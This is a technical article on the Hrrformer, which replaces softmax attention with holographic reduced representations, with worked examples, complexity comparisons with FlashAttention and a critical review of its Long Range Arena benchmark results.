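# Transformers That Replace Softmax Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations

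## Circular convolution, superposition and softmax attention

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text or the bytes of a file, in a stack of layers. In each layer, softmax attention carries content from one position of the sequence to another. It compares every position with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length. Tony Plate, then at the University of Toronto, proposed holographic reduced representations (HRRs) in a 1991 conference paper, *Holographic Reduced Representations*, as a way to store pairs of vectors in a single vector whose width stays fixed however many pairs it holds. *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, by Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023), introduced the Hrrformer, a transformer that replaces softmax attention with HRR operations and needs computation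 that grows only in proportion to length. They wanted it for malware detection, where a single program can be 100,000 bytes long or far longer. How much of what softmax attention does is preserved in the Hrrformer is disputed, and the answer depends on what each of the two operations computes.

### Softmax attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes attention as a mapping from a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output, all of them vectors. In a transformer layer all three usually come from the same input. The layer multiplies the vector at each position t by three learned matrices and obtains a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. To compute the output at position t, it takes the dot product of qₜ with every key in the sequence, divides each by √d, where d is the width of the keys, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

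sₜᵢ = qₜ · kᵢ / √d

wₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sₜⱼ)

The second line is the softmax, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The output is the weighted average Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ. If three keys score 3, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the output is close to a copy of the first value. If all three score the same, the output is the plain average. So attention can pick out one position or blend many, depending on the scores. The dot products are divided by √d because they tend to be large for high-dimensional vectors, and "Attention Is All You Need" suggests that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish and training stalls.

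In practice, a layer of width H splits its vectors into several heads of smaller width H', runs attention in each head separately, and joins the results.

If the T queries of a sequence are the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values form K and V in the same way, attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The product QKᵀ is a T × T table with one score for every pair of positions. Over all heads, the arithmetic grows as T²H, and an implementation that holds the table in memory needs room for T² numbers per head. The longest sequences on which Alam and colleagues ran their model had 131,072 positions. At that length, softmax attention has about 17 billion scores per head for one file, which take up some 69 gigabytes at four bytes each.

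### Binding and superposition

An HRR store has no entry per position. Its basic operation, binding, takes two vectors of width H and gives a third of the same width, which for long random vectors resembles neither of the two. Plate used circular convolution for this:

(x ⊛ y)ⱼ = Σₖ xₖ yⱼ₋ₖ

The entries are numbered from 0 to H − 1, and the subscript j − k wraps round, so −1 means the last entry. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995), the journal article that followed the conference paper, explains the operation as a compressed outer product. The outer product is the H-by-H table of all products of an entry of x with an entry of y, and circular convolution sums this table along its wrapped diagonals. This reduces H² products to H numbers, which suggests that some information is lost.

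Older associative memories kept the whole table, which let them hold more pairs and put fewer demands on the vectors, as Plate acknowledged. But they stored an association as a matrix and an item as a vector, so an association could not easily serve as an item in another association. Plate wanted to represent nested structures, such as a sentence inside a sentence, so he accepted the lower capacity and stricter requirements in exchange for a fixed width.

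Computing circular convolution directly takes H² multiplications. The Fourier transform makes it faster by rewriting each vector as H complex coefficients, one for each frequency. Convolving two vectors is equivalent to multiplying their coefficients at each frequency, so a program can transform both vectors, multiply them, and transform the result back in time proportional to H log H. This equivalence also explains why convolution, like ordinary multiplication, is commutative and associative, distributes over addition, and has an identity, the vector (1, 0, …, 0). Because convolution is commutative, x ⊛ y does not show which vector was the key and which was the value. Plate had already named matrix multiplication as one way to avoid this problem, though he did not know how noise would behave with it.

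To store several pairs, one adds them up:

t = k₁ ⊛ v₁ + k₂ ⊛ v₂ + …

This sum is the superposition, and it has the width of any single term. Unbinding recovers a value by convolving t with an inverse of its key. The simplest inverse, written k̄ here, leaves the first entry of the key in place and reverses the order of the rest. Because convolution distributes over addition, the result falls into two parts:

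k̄₁ ⊛ t ≈ v₁ + k̄₁ ⊛ k₂ ⊛ v₂ + …

Everything after v₁ is crosstalk noise, the contribution of the pairs nobody asked for.

### An example of width 4

This example uses the keys k₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, −1) and k₂ = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1), and the values v₁ = (1, 0, 1, 2) and v₂ = (1, 2, −1, 0). The first entry of k₁ ⊛ v₁ is ½·1 + ½·2 + ½·1 − ½·0 = 2. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Quantity | Vector |
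|---|---|
| First pair, k₁ ⊛ v₁ | (2, 1, 0, 1) |
| Second pair, k₂ ⊛ v₂ | (0, −1, 2, 1) |
| Superposition, t | (2, 0, 2, 2) |
| Inverse of the first key, k̄₁ | ½(1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Unbound vector, k̄₁ ⊛ t | (1, 1, 3, 1) |
| Value that went in, v₁ | (1, 0, 1, 2) |
| Crosstalk noise (the difference) | (0, 1, 2, −1) |

If the store held only the first pair, unbinding would return v₁ exactly, because this key has an exact inverse. All of the error therefore comes from the second pair. The error is v₂ with its entries shifted one place along, and it has the same norm as v₁, so we can't read v₁ directly from the result. We can still distinguish the two values with a dot product, since the unbound vector gives 6 with v₁ and 0 with v₂. We picked the numbers in this example to give clean scores, and in general the noise changes both.

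Plate relied on this comparison. His systems had a separate clean-up memory with a copy of every item they could produce. In his simulations, he took the dot product of the unbound vector with each stored item and kept the closest match. He acknowledged that a superposition has enough information to recognise an item among known candidates but not enough to reconstruct it. Three pairs drawn from 1,024 possible items amount to about 60 bits, a small amount for a 512-number vector to store. Softmax attention does not need a clean-up step because it keeps all T keys and values separate and uses them again for every query.

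### Plate's condition on the vectors

The comparison identifies the right item for statistical reasons. Plate showed that it is sufficient for the entries of every vector to be drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero and variance 1/H. The distribution can be Gaussian, or it can take the values +1/√H and −1/√H with equal probability. Such vectors have an expected length of one, and any two are nearly orthogonal because their dot product has mean zero and variance 1/H. Convolving such a key with its reversal gives a vector close to (1, 0, …, 0), so the reversal works as an inverse.

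Plate also calculated the variance of the scores. With two pairs in the store, the right value scores 1 on average with a variance of (7H + 4)/H², and a value that is not in the store scores 0 on average with a variance of (3H + 2)/H². At a width of H = 512, the standard deviations are about 0.12 and 0.08, so a wrong value rarely outscores the right one unless the list of candidates is very long. Each further pair adds about 1/H to both variances, which is harmless for a handful of pairs but becomes a serious problem with thousands.

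A trained network does not meet the condition. Alam and colleagues, who state it in the Gaussian form, acknowledge this for the Hrrformer, because its queries, keys and values come from earlier layers and are not random draws. According to Plate, the memory still works if the vectors resemble one another or if one vector occurs in more than one pair, but errors become more likely. Real sequences repeat words or bytes, so they can be expected to produce both.

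### Exact and approximate inverse

The choice of inverse also affects the noise. Each Fourier coefficient of a key has a magnitude r and an angle θ. The exact inverse has magnitude 1/r and angle −θ, so the key and its inverse multiply to 1 at every frequency. The reversed vector also has angle −θ but keeps the magnitude r, so Plate calls it the approximate inverse. The two inverses are equal when every r is 1, as for k₁ in the example, and Plate calls such vectors unitary. For any other key, the exact inverse amplifies the store's noise at frequencies where r is small, because it divides by r.

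The key (0.775, −0.225, −0.225, −0.225), for instance, has Fourier coefficients 0.1, 1, 1 and 1. If the other pairs leave an error of 0.1 in every entry of the superposition, unbinding with the exact inverse increases the error to 1 in every entry, while the approximate inverse shrinks it to 0.01. But the approximate inverse also shrinks the average of the wanted value to a hundredth of what it should be. The exact inverse is therefore better when the superposition holds only one pair and no noise, but usually not when it holds many pairs. Plate wrote in *Holographic Recurrent Networks* (1992) that the approximate inverse "generally gives more stable results".

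In a random vector that meets Plate's condition, roughly one coefficient in a hundred has a magnitude below 0.1, so a key of width 512 will typically have a few coefficients that small. Alam and colleagues nevertheless define unbinding in the Hrrformer with the exact inverse.

### HRR in neural networks before 2023

The 1992 paper was also the first of a few attempts to train networks that contain HRR operations. A recurrent network produces a sequence step by step, normally multiplying its hidden state by a learned matrix to carry it to the next step. Plate replaced this multiplication with convolution by a single key vector k. The code for the sequence "abc" is a + b ⊛ k + c ⊛ k ⊛ k, and each convolution with the inverse of k brings the next symbol to the front. A softmax output layer then gives the highest probability to the symbol whose weights most resemble the hidden state. This layer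 acts as the clean-up memory, and the Hrrformer later uses softmax in the same way.

Plate trained his networks on a dozen sequences of four symbols, froze everything except the code, and searched for codes that would generate new sequences of up to 16 symbols. With 16 hidden units, the holographic network could generate around 90% of the sequences up to length 12, and an ordinary recurrent network did worst of those he compared. The learned vectors held more than 1 bit per hidden unit, compared with about 0.1 bit per element for random vectors. This is good early evidence that Plate's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that training can find vectors that interfere less than random ones. But the task was easier than storing arbitrary pairs in one pass, because the alphabet had three letters and a gradient search fitted a code to each test sequence separately.

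*Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2015) took a related approach, adapting the stored vectors themselves so that known facts became easier to retrieve. The closest forerunner of the Hrrformer is *Associative Long Short-Term Memory* (Danihelka, Wayne and colleagues, 2016), which added an associative store to the LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what its memory cells keep. It uses complex-valued vectors, which are bound by multiplying them entry by entry and unbound by multiplying by the complex conjugate of the key, the counterpart of Plate's approximate inverse. In *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations*, Yeung, Zou and colleagues (2024) call this scheme Fourier HRR when all entries have magnitude 1, and they credit it with avoiding the build-up of noise in real-valued HRR.

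Alam and colleagues write that the Associative LSTM took inspiration from HRR without using its operations. That seems a little ungenerous, because multiplying complex vectors entry by entry is circular convolution carried out in the Fourier domain, and Plate pointed out in 1995 that a system could do all its HRR calculations there.

Danihelka and colleagues added redundancy because they found that applying HRR directly stored its contents with heavy losses. Their network keeps several copies of the superposition. For each copy, it shuffles the entries of the key with a different fixed random permutation before binding. At retrieval, it unbinds the value from every copy and averages the results. The wanted value is the same in each result but the noise differs, so averaging cancels part of the noise. The variance of the remaining noise is proportional to the number of stored items divided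 by the number of copies. They tested this by storing up to 100 photographs of 110 by 110 pixels in one memory, and the squared error followed the prediction.

The trained network did well on tasks that required looking things up. In one test of associative recall, it read only one to four assignments of a character to a variable name, then had to give the character for one of the variables. With four or eight copies it solved this easily, while an LSTM with four times as many units learned more slowly. On an arithmetic task, the extra copies hurt performance until the network could read and write with three keys at each step. On English Wikipedia text, it performed about as well as a plain LSTM.

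Danihelka and colleagues expected the retrieval error to stay roughly constant if the number of copies grows with the number of items. A transformer that stores one pair per position would then need a number of copies proportional to T. Each of the T queries would have to read every copy, so the arithmetic would again grow as T²H.

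## The case that HRR algebra reproduces attention: how the Hrrformer works

Each head of the Hrrformer keeps one superposition, whatever the sequence length, and no redundant copies, so Alam and colleagues expect retrieval to be very noisy. They therefore turn each unbound vector into a single score and use it to weight a clean value that the layer still has. They concede that the result is "not mathematically equivalent" to standard attention, but argue that it follows the same logic, in that queries are matched against keys and the strength of the match determines how much of each value is returned. The rest of the transformer is unchanged.

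### From keys and values to weights

Like any attention layer, this one computes queries, keys and values and splits them into heads of width H'. In each head it binds every key to the value at the same position and adds up the results:

β = Σᵢ kᵢ ⊛ vᵢ

The layer then unbinds β with each query:

v̂ₜ = qₜ† ⊛ β

The dagger stands for the exact inverse. If qₜ resembles one of the keys, v̂ₜ should resemble the value bound to that key.

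These two steps are the best reason to think that HRR algebra can do the work of attention. Convolution distributes over addition, so v̂ₜ is a sum with one term, qₜ† ⊛ kᵢ ⊛ vᵢ, for every stored pair. With Plate's approximate inverse, which only reverses the query, the first entry of q̄ₜ ⊛ kᵢ is exactly the dot product qₜ · kᵢ. Softmax attention computes the same number for the same pair, before scaling. Convolving with vᵢ then gives one copy of vᵢ multiplied by this dot product, plus H' − 1 copies whose entries have moved along by one or more places, each multiplied by another entry of q̄ₜ ⊛ kᵢ. Over all pairs, this comes to

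v̂ₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ + shifted copies

The first part is a sum of all values weighted by query-key dot products, which is attention without the scaling and softmax. The shifted copies are the crosstalk and distortion, and each key-value pair contributes 63 of them in a head of width 64. Using the exact inverse changes only the magnitudes of the query's Fourier coefficients in this formula.

The Hrrformer does not output v̂ₜ. It compares v̂ₜ with the value at position t by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors and lies between −1 and 1. A softmax over all T similarities gives the weights, and each value comes back multiplied by its own weight:

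aₜ = cos(vₜ, v̂ₜ)

w = softmax(a₁, …, a_T)

outputₜ = wₜ vₜ

So aₜ is high when the query at position t retrieves something similar to vₜ, for instance because the query resembles the key at that position. If the query instead retrieves the value from position 50, the layer still compares the result with vₜ, not v₅₀. Each Hrrformer head therefore has T weights in total, whereas a softmax attention head has T weights per query.

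### The published code

Alam and colleagues wrote the layer in JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, and released it on GitHub. A listing in their paper has the following steps, where B is the number of sequences processed at once and h is the number of heads.

| Code | What it does | Shape of the result |
|---|---|---|
| `dense` (three times) | Applies the learned matrices for q, k and v | (B, T, H) |
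| `split` | Divides each vector among the heads | (B, h, T, H') |
| `binding(k, v)` | Binds each key to its value | (B, h, T, H') |
| `np.sum(bind, axis=-2)` | Adds up all positions to form β | (B, h, 1, H') |
| `unbinding(bind, q)` | Unbinds β with every query | (B, h, T, H') |
| `similarity(v, vp)` | Computes the cosine similarities | (B, h, T, 1) |
| `softmax(scale, axis=-2)` | Turns them into weights over positions | (B, h, T, 1) |
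| `weight * v` | Multiplies each value by its weight | (B, h, T, H') |
| `merge`, `dense` | Joins the heads and applies a last learned matrix | (B, T, H) |

A comment in the listing gives the shape of `weight * v` as (B, h, 1, H'), as if the layer summed the weighted values over the T positions. No line computes that sum, and the next step needs all T positions, so the comment appears to be a mistake.

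The listing also has an optional mask, which can hide the padding in a short sequence. It subtracts a billion from the score of each hidden position, which makes its weight practically zero. But the hidden positions have already been added into β by then, so they add crosstalk to every query unless their keys or values are zero. The mask also has only one entry per position, so it can't hide later positions from earlier ones while leaving them visible to others, which a transformer that generates text needs to do. The published layer suits classification, where the model processes the whole sequence before producing an output.

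Binding, unbinding and similarity come from a software library called hrr. According to its documentation, the library also has a projection that gives every Fourier coefficient a magnitude of 1, which keeps the inverse numerically stable. The Hrrformer listing doesn't call this projection, so nothing in it prevents small coefficients in a query from amplifying the noise.

### Two tokens

The width-4 vectors from the earlier example are enough to run the layer by hand. The keys are k₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, −1) and k₂ = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1), and their superposition with the two values is β = (2, 0, 2, 2). Suppose both tokens' queries equal k₂, the key of the second token.

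| Quantity | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound vector, v̂ₜ | (1, 3, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 1, 1) |
| Own value, vₜ | (1, 0, 1, 2) | (1, 2, −1, 0) |
| Cosine similarity, aₜ | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Weight, wₜ | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Hrrformer output | (0.44, 0, 0.44, 0.88) | (0.56, 1.12, −0.56, 0) |
| Softmax attention output | (1, 1.24, −0.24, 0.76) | (1, 1.24, −0.24, 0.76) |

Both queries retrieve the right answer from the store, since the unbound vector has a dot product of 6 with v₂ and only 4 with v₁. In softmax attention, both positions receive the same blend, 38% of v₁ and 62% of v₂. In the Hrrformer, the second token gets the larger weight, but the first token's output is a scaled-down copy of its own value and contains none of v₂.

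If each query equals its own key instead, the unbound vectors are (1, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 1). Both similarities are 0.71, and each value is scaled to half its length.

### Why the layer needs a softmax

When Alam and colleagues used v̂ₜ directly, the network did no better than random guessing. They report this in one sentence, without naming the task or giving a figure. The result is still important because v̂ₜ is the only vector in the layer that, like the output of softmax attention, holds a mixture of values retrieved for a particular query.

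A rough calculation shows that the unbound vector v̂ₜ contains little of the wanted value when there are many key-value pairs. Suppose the keys are random with Fourier magnitudes of 1, the values are random and equally long, and the query matches one key exactly. Then v̂ₜ is the sum of T equally long vectors in unrelated directions, one of which is the wanted value, so its cosine similarity to that value is about 1/√T. For two pairs that is 0.71, and an example in the hrr documentation, with vectors of width 256, gives 0.75. For 4,000 pairs, one for each character of the film reviews on which Alam and colleagues tested the Hrrformer, it is 0.016.

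Alam and colleagues argue that the noise has a similar magnitude in every aₜ, so the softmax removes it as it would remove a constant added to all its inputs. Such a constant has no effect because exp(a + c) = exp(a)exp(c) and the factor exp(c) cancels in the division. For example, the scores 0.7, 0 and 0 give the same weights as 1, 0.3 and 0.3.

But the softmax cancels only a shift common to all the scores, and noise of similar magnitude can still differ between positions. If the noise is −0.3 at the first position, +0.3 at the second and 0 at the third, the scores become 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The first weight falls from 0.50 to 0.39, and the second rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The two-token example has the same problem. The unbound vector (1, 3, 1, 1) is v₂ plus a crosstalk vector (0, 1, 2, 1), which adds 4 to the dot product with v₁ and nothing to the dot product with v₂. Crosstalk therefore changes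 the dot products from 0 and 6 to 4 and 6, and the softmax cannot restore the original gap of 6.

In an appendix, Alam and colleagues support their argument with an example that uses vectors of width 2. The store is a ⊛ b + c ⊛ d, and they write out its response to two noisy queries, a + z and c + z. Both formulas contain the same two sums of products, and they infer from this that the noise is alike. But these sums are the two entries of the store, so they appear in the response to every query. Each formula multiplies them by the entries of its own query and divides by the product of that query's Fourier coefficients, so the responses can differ in size and sign.

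The response in the appendix also differs from the score that the layer uses. It is the dot product of the store with the inverse of a query, whereas Plate's test and the layer's score aₜ both compare the unbound vector with a value. Alam and colleagues expect the response to be about 1 for a stored key. Under Plate's condition on the vectors, however, it is centred on 0, because b and d are as likely to occur as −b and −d, and changing both signs changes the sign of the response.

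Some of the noise is constant or nearly constant across positions. In a trained network, the values in a head may all share a component m, and the inverses of the queries may all share a component p. Every vₜ · v̂ₜ then includes the dot product of m with p ⊛ β, which is the same at each position. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors makes these contributions a little unequal, but the softmax still removes most of them. Plate's condition rules out such shared components because it requires independent entries with mean zero, so the argument does hold for one kind of noise that comes from breaking the condition.

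It does not work for ordinary crosstalk, which depends on qₜ and vₜ and so varies by position. In a head of width 64, which Alam and colleagues use for the film reviews, the cosine similarity of two unrelated random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.125, about eight times the 0.016 expected from a correct match among 4,000 pairs. Training may find vectors that interfere less, but a softmax can't separate the match from the crosstalk once both are in the same score.

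The softmax also selects much less sharply than the clean-up memory in Plate's systems, which picked the closest item and discarded the rest. Because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, the largest weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest. Among 4,000 positions, no weight can exceed about 0.18%, against an average of 0.025%. Standard softmax attention has no such limit because its dot products are unbounded. Alam and colleagues also tried removing the limit by multiplying the similarities by an adjustable factor before the softmax, but found no meaningful difference in the results. This suggests that either their tasks did not need this layer to focus sharply on a few positions, or the layer did not learn to do so.

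A simpler explanation for why the layer learns when v̂ₜ alone does not is that the layer uses v̂ₜ only to compute the score. Every output is a clean value times a positive weight, so noise in the score can change the value's length but not its direction. Even with completely random scores, the layer would pass the content of each position on to the next layer intact. The values would be much shorter, because the weights average 1/T and the layer does not add the weighted values up.

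### The all-pairs theorem

To show that this procedure still does what attention does, Alam and colleagues offer a theorem: Hrrformer attention "approximates an all-pairs interaction between all queries and key-values". The proof starts from the score, cos(vₜ, qₜ† ⊛ Σᵢ kᵢ ⊛ vᵢ), and moves the query inside the sum. As printed, the result is

cos(vₜ, Σᵢ qᵢ† ⊛ kᵢ ⊛ vᵢ)

The query's subscript has changed from t to i, which does not follow from the distributive law. In the printed formula, each query is paired only with the key at its own position, so there are T query-key pairs, not T². The sum would also be the same for every t. In the two-token example with each query equal to its own key, it would be v₁ + v₂ = (2, 2, 0, 2) at both positions, but the layer computes (1, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 1).

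The mistake is easily fixed by keeping the query's subscript at t, which gives the sum Σᵢ qₜ† ⊛ kᵢ ⊛ vᵢ. Query t is then combined with every key, so across all positions every query is combined with every key. In that sense the theorem holds exactly. The word "approximates" refers to noise terms that the proof leaves unspecified, and there is no bound on how far the scores or outputs can differ from those of softmax attention.

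The remaining property is fairly weak. Adding up all the keys and taking the dot product of each query with the total also gives a sum over all pairs, because qₜ · (k₁ + … + k_T) = qₜ · k₁ + … + qₜ · k_T. This also takes linear time, but nobody could tell from the total which key the query matched. Softmax attention can favour one value over another because it uses the T dot products separately. The Hrrformer binds each key to its value before adding, so its sum keeps some of this information. How much a query can recover depends on the crosstalk, which the theorem does not cover.

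### Time and memory

The reason to accept this noise is that the layer's time and memory grow only linearly with the sequence length T. One binding or unbinding takes time proportional to H log H, and the layer does T of each. The sum, the similarities and the weighting each take time proportional to TH, so the total is O(TH log H), meaning that it grows no faster than TH log H. With several heads, log H becomes log H', where H' is the smaller width of each head. The memory is O(TH), because the queries, keys, values, bound pairs and unbound vectors each need T × H numbers, and β needs only H. Softmax attention takes O(T²H) time, and O(T²) memory per head if the program stores the table of scores.

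Alam and colleagues call binding and unbinding the dominant cost of their layer. This is true only if one leaves out the four learned matrices, each of which takes H² multiplications per position. At the width of 256 that they use for malware, H² is 65,536, while H log₂ H is 2,048. Standard attention needs the same four matrices, so including them makes the advantage smaller:

- For a file of 131,072 bytes, the matrices take about 34 billion multiplications. The two large matrix products in softmax attention, QKᵀ and the weights times V, take another 8.8 trillion. The Hrrformer avoids those, and needs less than a two-hundredth of the total.
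- For a sequence of 1,000 positions, the matrices take about 260 million and the two products about 510 million. The Hrrformer saves less than two-thirds of the total.

These figures cover only the attention layer, and the time that a real program takes also depends on how it uses the hardware.

### Exact attention without the table of scores

The memory half of the comparison was already out of date when the Hrrformer appeared. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory*, pointed out that a program can compute softmax attention without ever holding all the scores. For one query, the output is

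Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

For each query, the program goes through the keys and values in order. It keeps running totals for the top of this fraction, a vector, and the bottom, a single number, and divides the first by the second at the end. Scores of about 89 or more would make the exponential overflow in the usual number formats, so the program also tracks the largest score so far, subtracts it from the others, and rescales both totals whenever it finds a larger one. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as before.

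On one TPUv3, a Google chip for machine learning, Rabe and Staats reduced the extra memory for one head at 16,384 positions from 1 gigabyte to 17 megabytes, which lowered speed by about 13%. During training, the extra memory fell from 2 gigabytes to 64 megabytes, but the computation ran about 35% slower because the program had to recompute scores it had not kept. They also ran a head on about a million positions with 256 megabytes of extra memory. The time still grew quadratically with the number of positions, from 2.8 seconds at 262,144 positions to 45 seconds at four times as many.

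*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) made the same idea fast on graphics processors. These chips have a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to the arithmetic units. Standard attention writes the table of scores to main memory and reads it back, which takes most of the time. FlashAttention loads blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory and updates the running totals there, without ever writing the table to main memory. In a test with 1,024 positions, it did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved 4.4 gigabytes instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

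Dao and colleagues proved that the algorithm computes exact softmax attention in O(T²H') time per head, using O(T) memory beyond its inputs and output. The extra memory holds two numbers per query, the largest score and the running total. At 131,072 positions, this takes about one megabyte per head, compared with 69 gigabytes for the table. The saving also let them train a transformer to judge whether a path connects two points in an image of 16,384 pixels. Earlier transformers had run out of memory on this task or scored no better than chance, which is 50%. Theirs reached 61.4% accuracy.

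The O(T²) memory that Alam and colleagues attribute to attention applies only to programs that store the full table of attention scores. FlashAttention needs O(TH) memory, including inputs and outputs, which is the same order as the Hrrformer, but the difference in time complexity remains. In their own tests, Dao and colleagues found that some approximate linear-complexity methods became faster than FlashAttention at sequence lengths between 512 and 1,024.

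Programmers have since tuned the method to newer chips. *FlashAttention-4* targets Nvidia's Blackwell processors. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, concludes that the FlashAttention family computes exact attention at speeds competitive with approximate methods, though the gains depend on the hardware and are modest on older processors. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search for faster attention programs, explains that working in blocks has moved the bottleneck from memory traffic to arithmetic. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the length. The timings of Rabe and Staats imply about 0.7 seconds for one head at 131,072 positions, or nearly 6 seconds per file for a single layer with eight such heads, before any training step.

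## The evidence for the Hrrformer: accuracy, speed and memory

Alam and colleagues tested the Hrrformer on two benchmarks: Long Range Arena (LRA), a set of classification tasks for comparing fast alternatives to softmax attention, and EMBER, a collection of Windows programs labelled malicious or benign. They report accuracy near or above that of the best attention models on both benchmarks, with much less time and memory. The EMBER results are more convincing because they trained every model themselves under the same conditions. On LRA, most of the Hrrformer's lead over the standard transformer comes from one task on which the transformer had not finished training. The largest speed figures come from comparing a one-layer Hrrformer with a six-layer competing model.

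### Scores on Long Range Arena

*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) sets six tasks. A model must evaluate nested operations on lists of digits (ListOps), classify film reviews character by character (Text), decide whether a citation links two scientific papers (Retrieval), and recognise objects in small greyscale pictures, read as a sequence of pixels (Image). In Pathfinder, it must tell whether a dashed line connects two circles in a picture of 1,024 pixels, and Path-X is the same task with 16,384 pixels. Guessing scores about 10% on ListOps and Image and 50% on the others.

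The Hrrformer's main rivals on LRA reduce the computation attention needs in different ways. *Luna* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2021) packs the sequence into a fixed number of vectors (256 in Luna-256) with one attention step, then lets every position attend to those vectors in a second step. H-Transformer-1D computes attention in detail between nearby positions and more coarsely between distant ones. *FNet* (Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) replaces attention with a Fourier transform, which mixes the positions without any learned parameters. Alam and his co-authors write the name as F-Net.

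| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| Transformer, re-run by Ma and colleagues | 37.11 | 65.21 | 79.14 | 42.94 | 71.83 | 59.24 |
| F-Net | 35.33 | 65.11 | 59.61 | 38.67 | 77.78 | 55.30 |
| H-Transformer-1D | 49.53 | 78.69 | 63.99 | 46.05 | 68.78 | 61.41 |
| Luna-256 | 37.98 | 65.78 | 79.56 | 47.86 | 78.55 | 61.95 |
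| Hrrformer, one layer | 38.79 | 66.50 | 75.40 | 48.47 | 70.71 | 59.97 |
| Hrrformer, two to six layers | 39.98 | 65.38 | 76.15 | 50.45 | 72.17 | 60.83 |

All the figures are percentages. The re-run transformer is not in the comparison that Alam and colleagues published, and they print F-Net's average as 54.42, although its five scores average 55.30. Every model they list fails Path-X, so the averages cover the other five tasks. (The FlashAttention transformer, which beat chance on this task, is not on their list, and later models have scored far higher on the whole benchmark.)

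The deeper Hrrformer has the best Image score and the third-best average, 1.12 points behind Luna-256. It also beats the original transformer on all five tasks, and Luna-256 is the only rival that does the same. Alam and colleagues claim this for the one-layer model too, but it scores 70.71 on Pathfinder and the transformer scores 71.40. The claim was true in the 2022 workshop version, where they reported 72.79 for the one-layer model, so it was probably left over from that version. In the conclusion of the 2023 paper, they also mistakenly attribute the deeper model's 60.83% average to a single layer.

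The two versions also give a rough idea of how much the scores vary. From the first to the second, the one-layer model lost 2.1 points on Pathfinder, and the deeper one gained 2.0 on Image and 1.7 on ListOps. A new learning-rate schedule may explain the Pathfinder and Image changes, but the ListOps schedule apparently stayed the same. The tables give one score per task, with no spread over repeated runs. Differences of a point or less, such as the deeper model's 0.77-point lead over the transformer on Pathfinder, are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

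### Borrowed baselines

Alam and colleagues copied the rival models' LRA scores from earlier papers, explaining that they lacked the computing power to run the models themselves. The benchmark's rules permit this. Tay and colleagues let others reuse their scores if the model size stays the same, there is no pretraining, and the tasks are unaltered. They also warn that tuning could change the models' ranking.

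Ma and colleagues had already found in 2021 that models on the Retrieval task had not converged after the original benchmark's 5,000 training steps. When they trained for 20,000 steps, the transformer's score rose from 57.46 to 79.14. The Hrrformer comparison uses the Luna-256 score from this longer training but the transformer's score from the shorter training.

Retrieval accounts for 58% of the deeper Hrrformer's average lead of 6.4 points over the transformer. Against the re-run transformer, the deeper Hrrformer's average lead is 1.6 points and the one-layer Hrrformer's is 0.7. Nearly all of the 1.6-point lead comes from Image, where the deeper Hrrformer is 7.5 points ahead. On the other four tasks, it averages 63.4 and the re-run transformer averages 63.3.

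This is still a respectable result for a layer whose computation grows linearly with sequence length. But it is weak evidence that HRR attention is better than softmax attention, because the Image models differ in other ways too. Tay and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) with a learning rate of 0.01 and learned position vectors. The Hrrformer was trained for 20 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and decayed, and it used fixed position vectors.

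The Hrrformer may also have been larger. Its vectors are 256 wide on Image and 1,024 wide on Pathfinder, while Tay and his co-authors give the width of their queries, keys and values as 64 and 128. If those are widths per head, the total widths match, because the models have four heads on Image and eight on Pathfinder. If they are totals, the Hrrformer was four times as wide on Image and eight times as wide on Pathfinder, which would break the rule about model size.

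Image scores are sensitive to such choices. Tay and colleagues raised the standard transformer's score from 42.44% to 61.72% by adding two-dimensional position information, and to 75.32% by putting a small convolutional network in front of the model. Both changes break the benchmark's rules, but each raised the score by far more than the 7.5 points at issue here.

### Did the Hrrformer need a tenth of the training?

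Alam and colleagues list 20 training epochs for the Hrrformer and 200 for every other model in their comparison, and conclude that the Hrrformer converges ten times faster. However, Tay and colleagues trained for 200 epochs only on Image and Pathfinder. On Text, they trained for 20,000 steps with 32 reviews per step. The training set has about 25,000 reviews, judging by the timings in the Hrrformer paper, so this is roughly 26 epochs, or 1.3 times as many as the Hrrformer had.

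On Retrieval, the baseline trained for 5,000 steps with a batch size of 32, which covered 160,000 pairs of papers. The Hrrformer's 20 epochs would cover fewer pairs only if the training set had fewer than 8,000, so it almost certainly trained for longer than the baseline, which it beat by 19 points.

Even on Image and Pathfinder, the tenfold figure compares how long people chose to train the models, not how much training the models needed. Alam and colleagues plot learning curves showing that the Hrrformer is already competitive after 10 epochs on most tasks. They have no such curves for the other models, which might also have been close to their final scores by epoch 20.

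### The two versions of Pathfinder

Pathfinder has an "easy" and a "hard" version. According to Alam and colleagues, the original benchmark scores are for the hard version, but the released code runs the easy one unless the user changes a setting. They asked other groups which version they had used. The F-Net group had used the easy version, Luna's score is for the hard one, and the remaining groups had not replied. Alam and colleagues reported their own scores on the hard version and assumed that everyone else's scores were also for that version.

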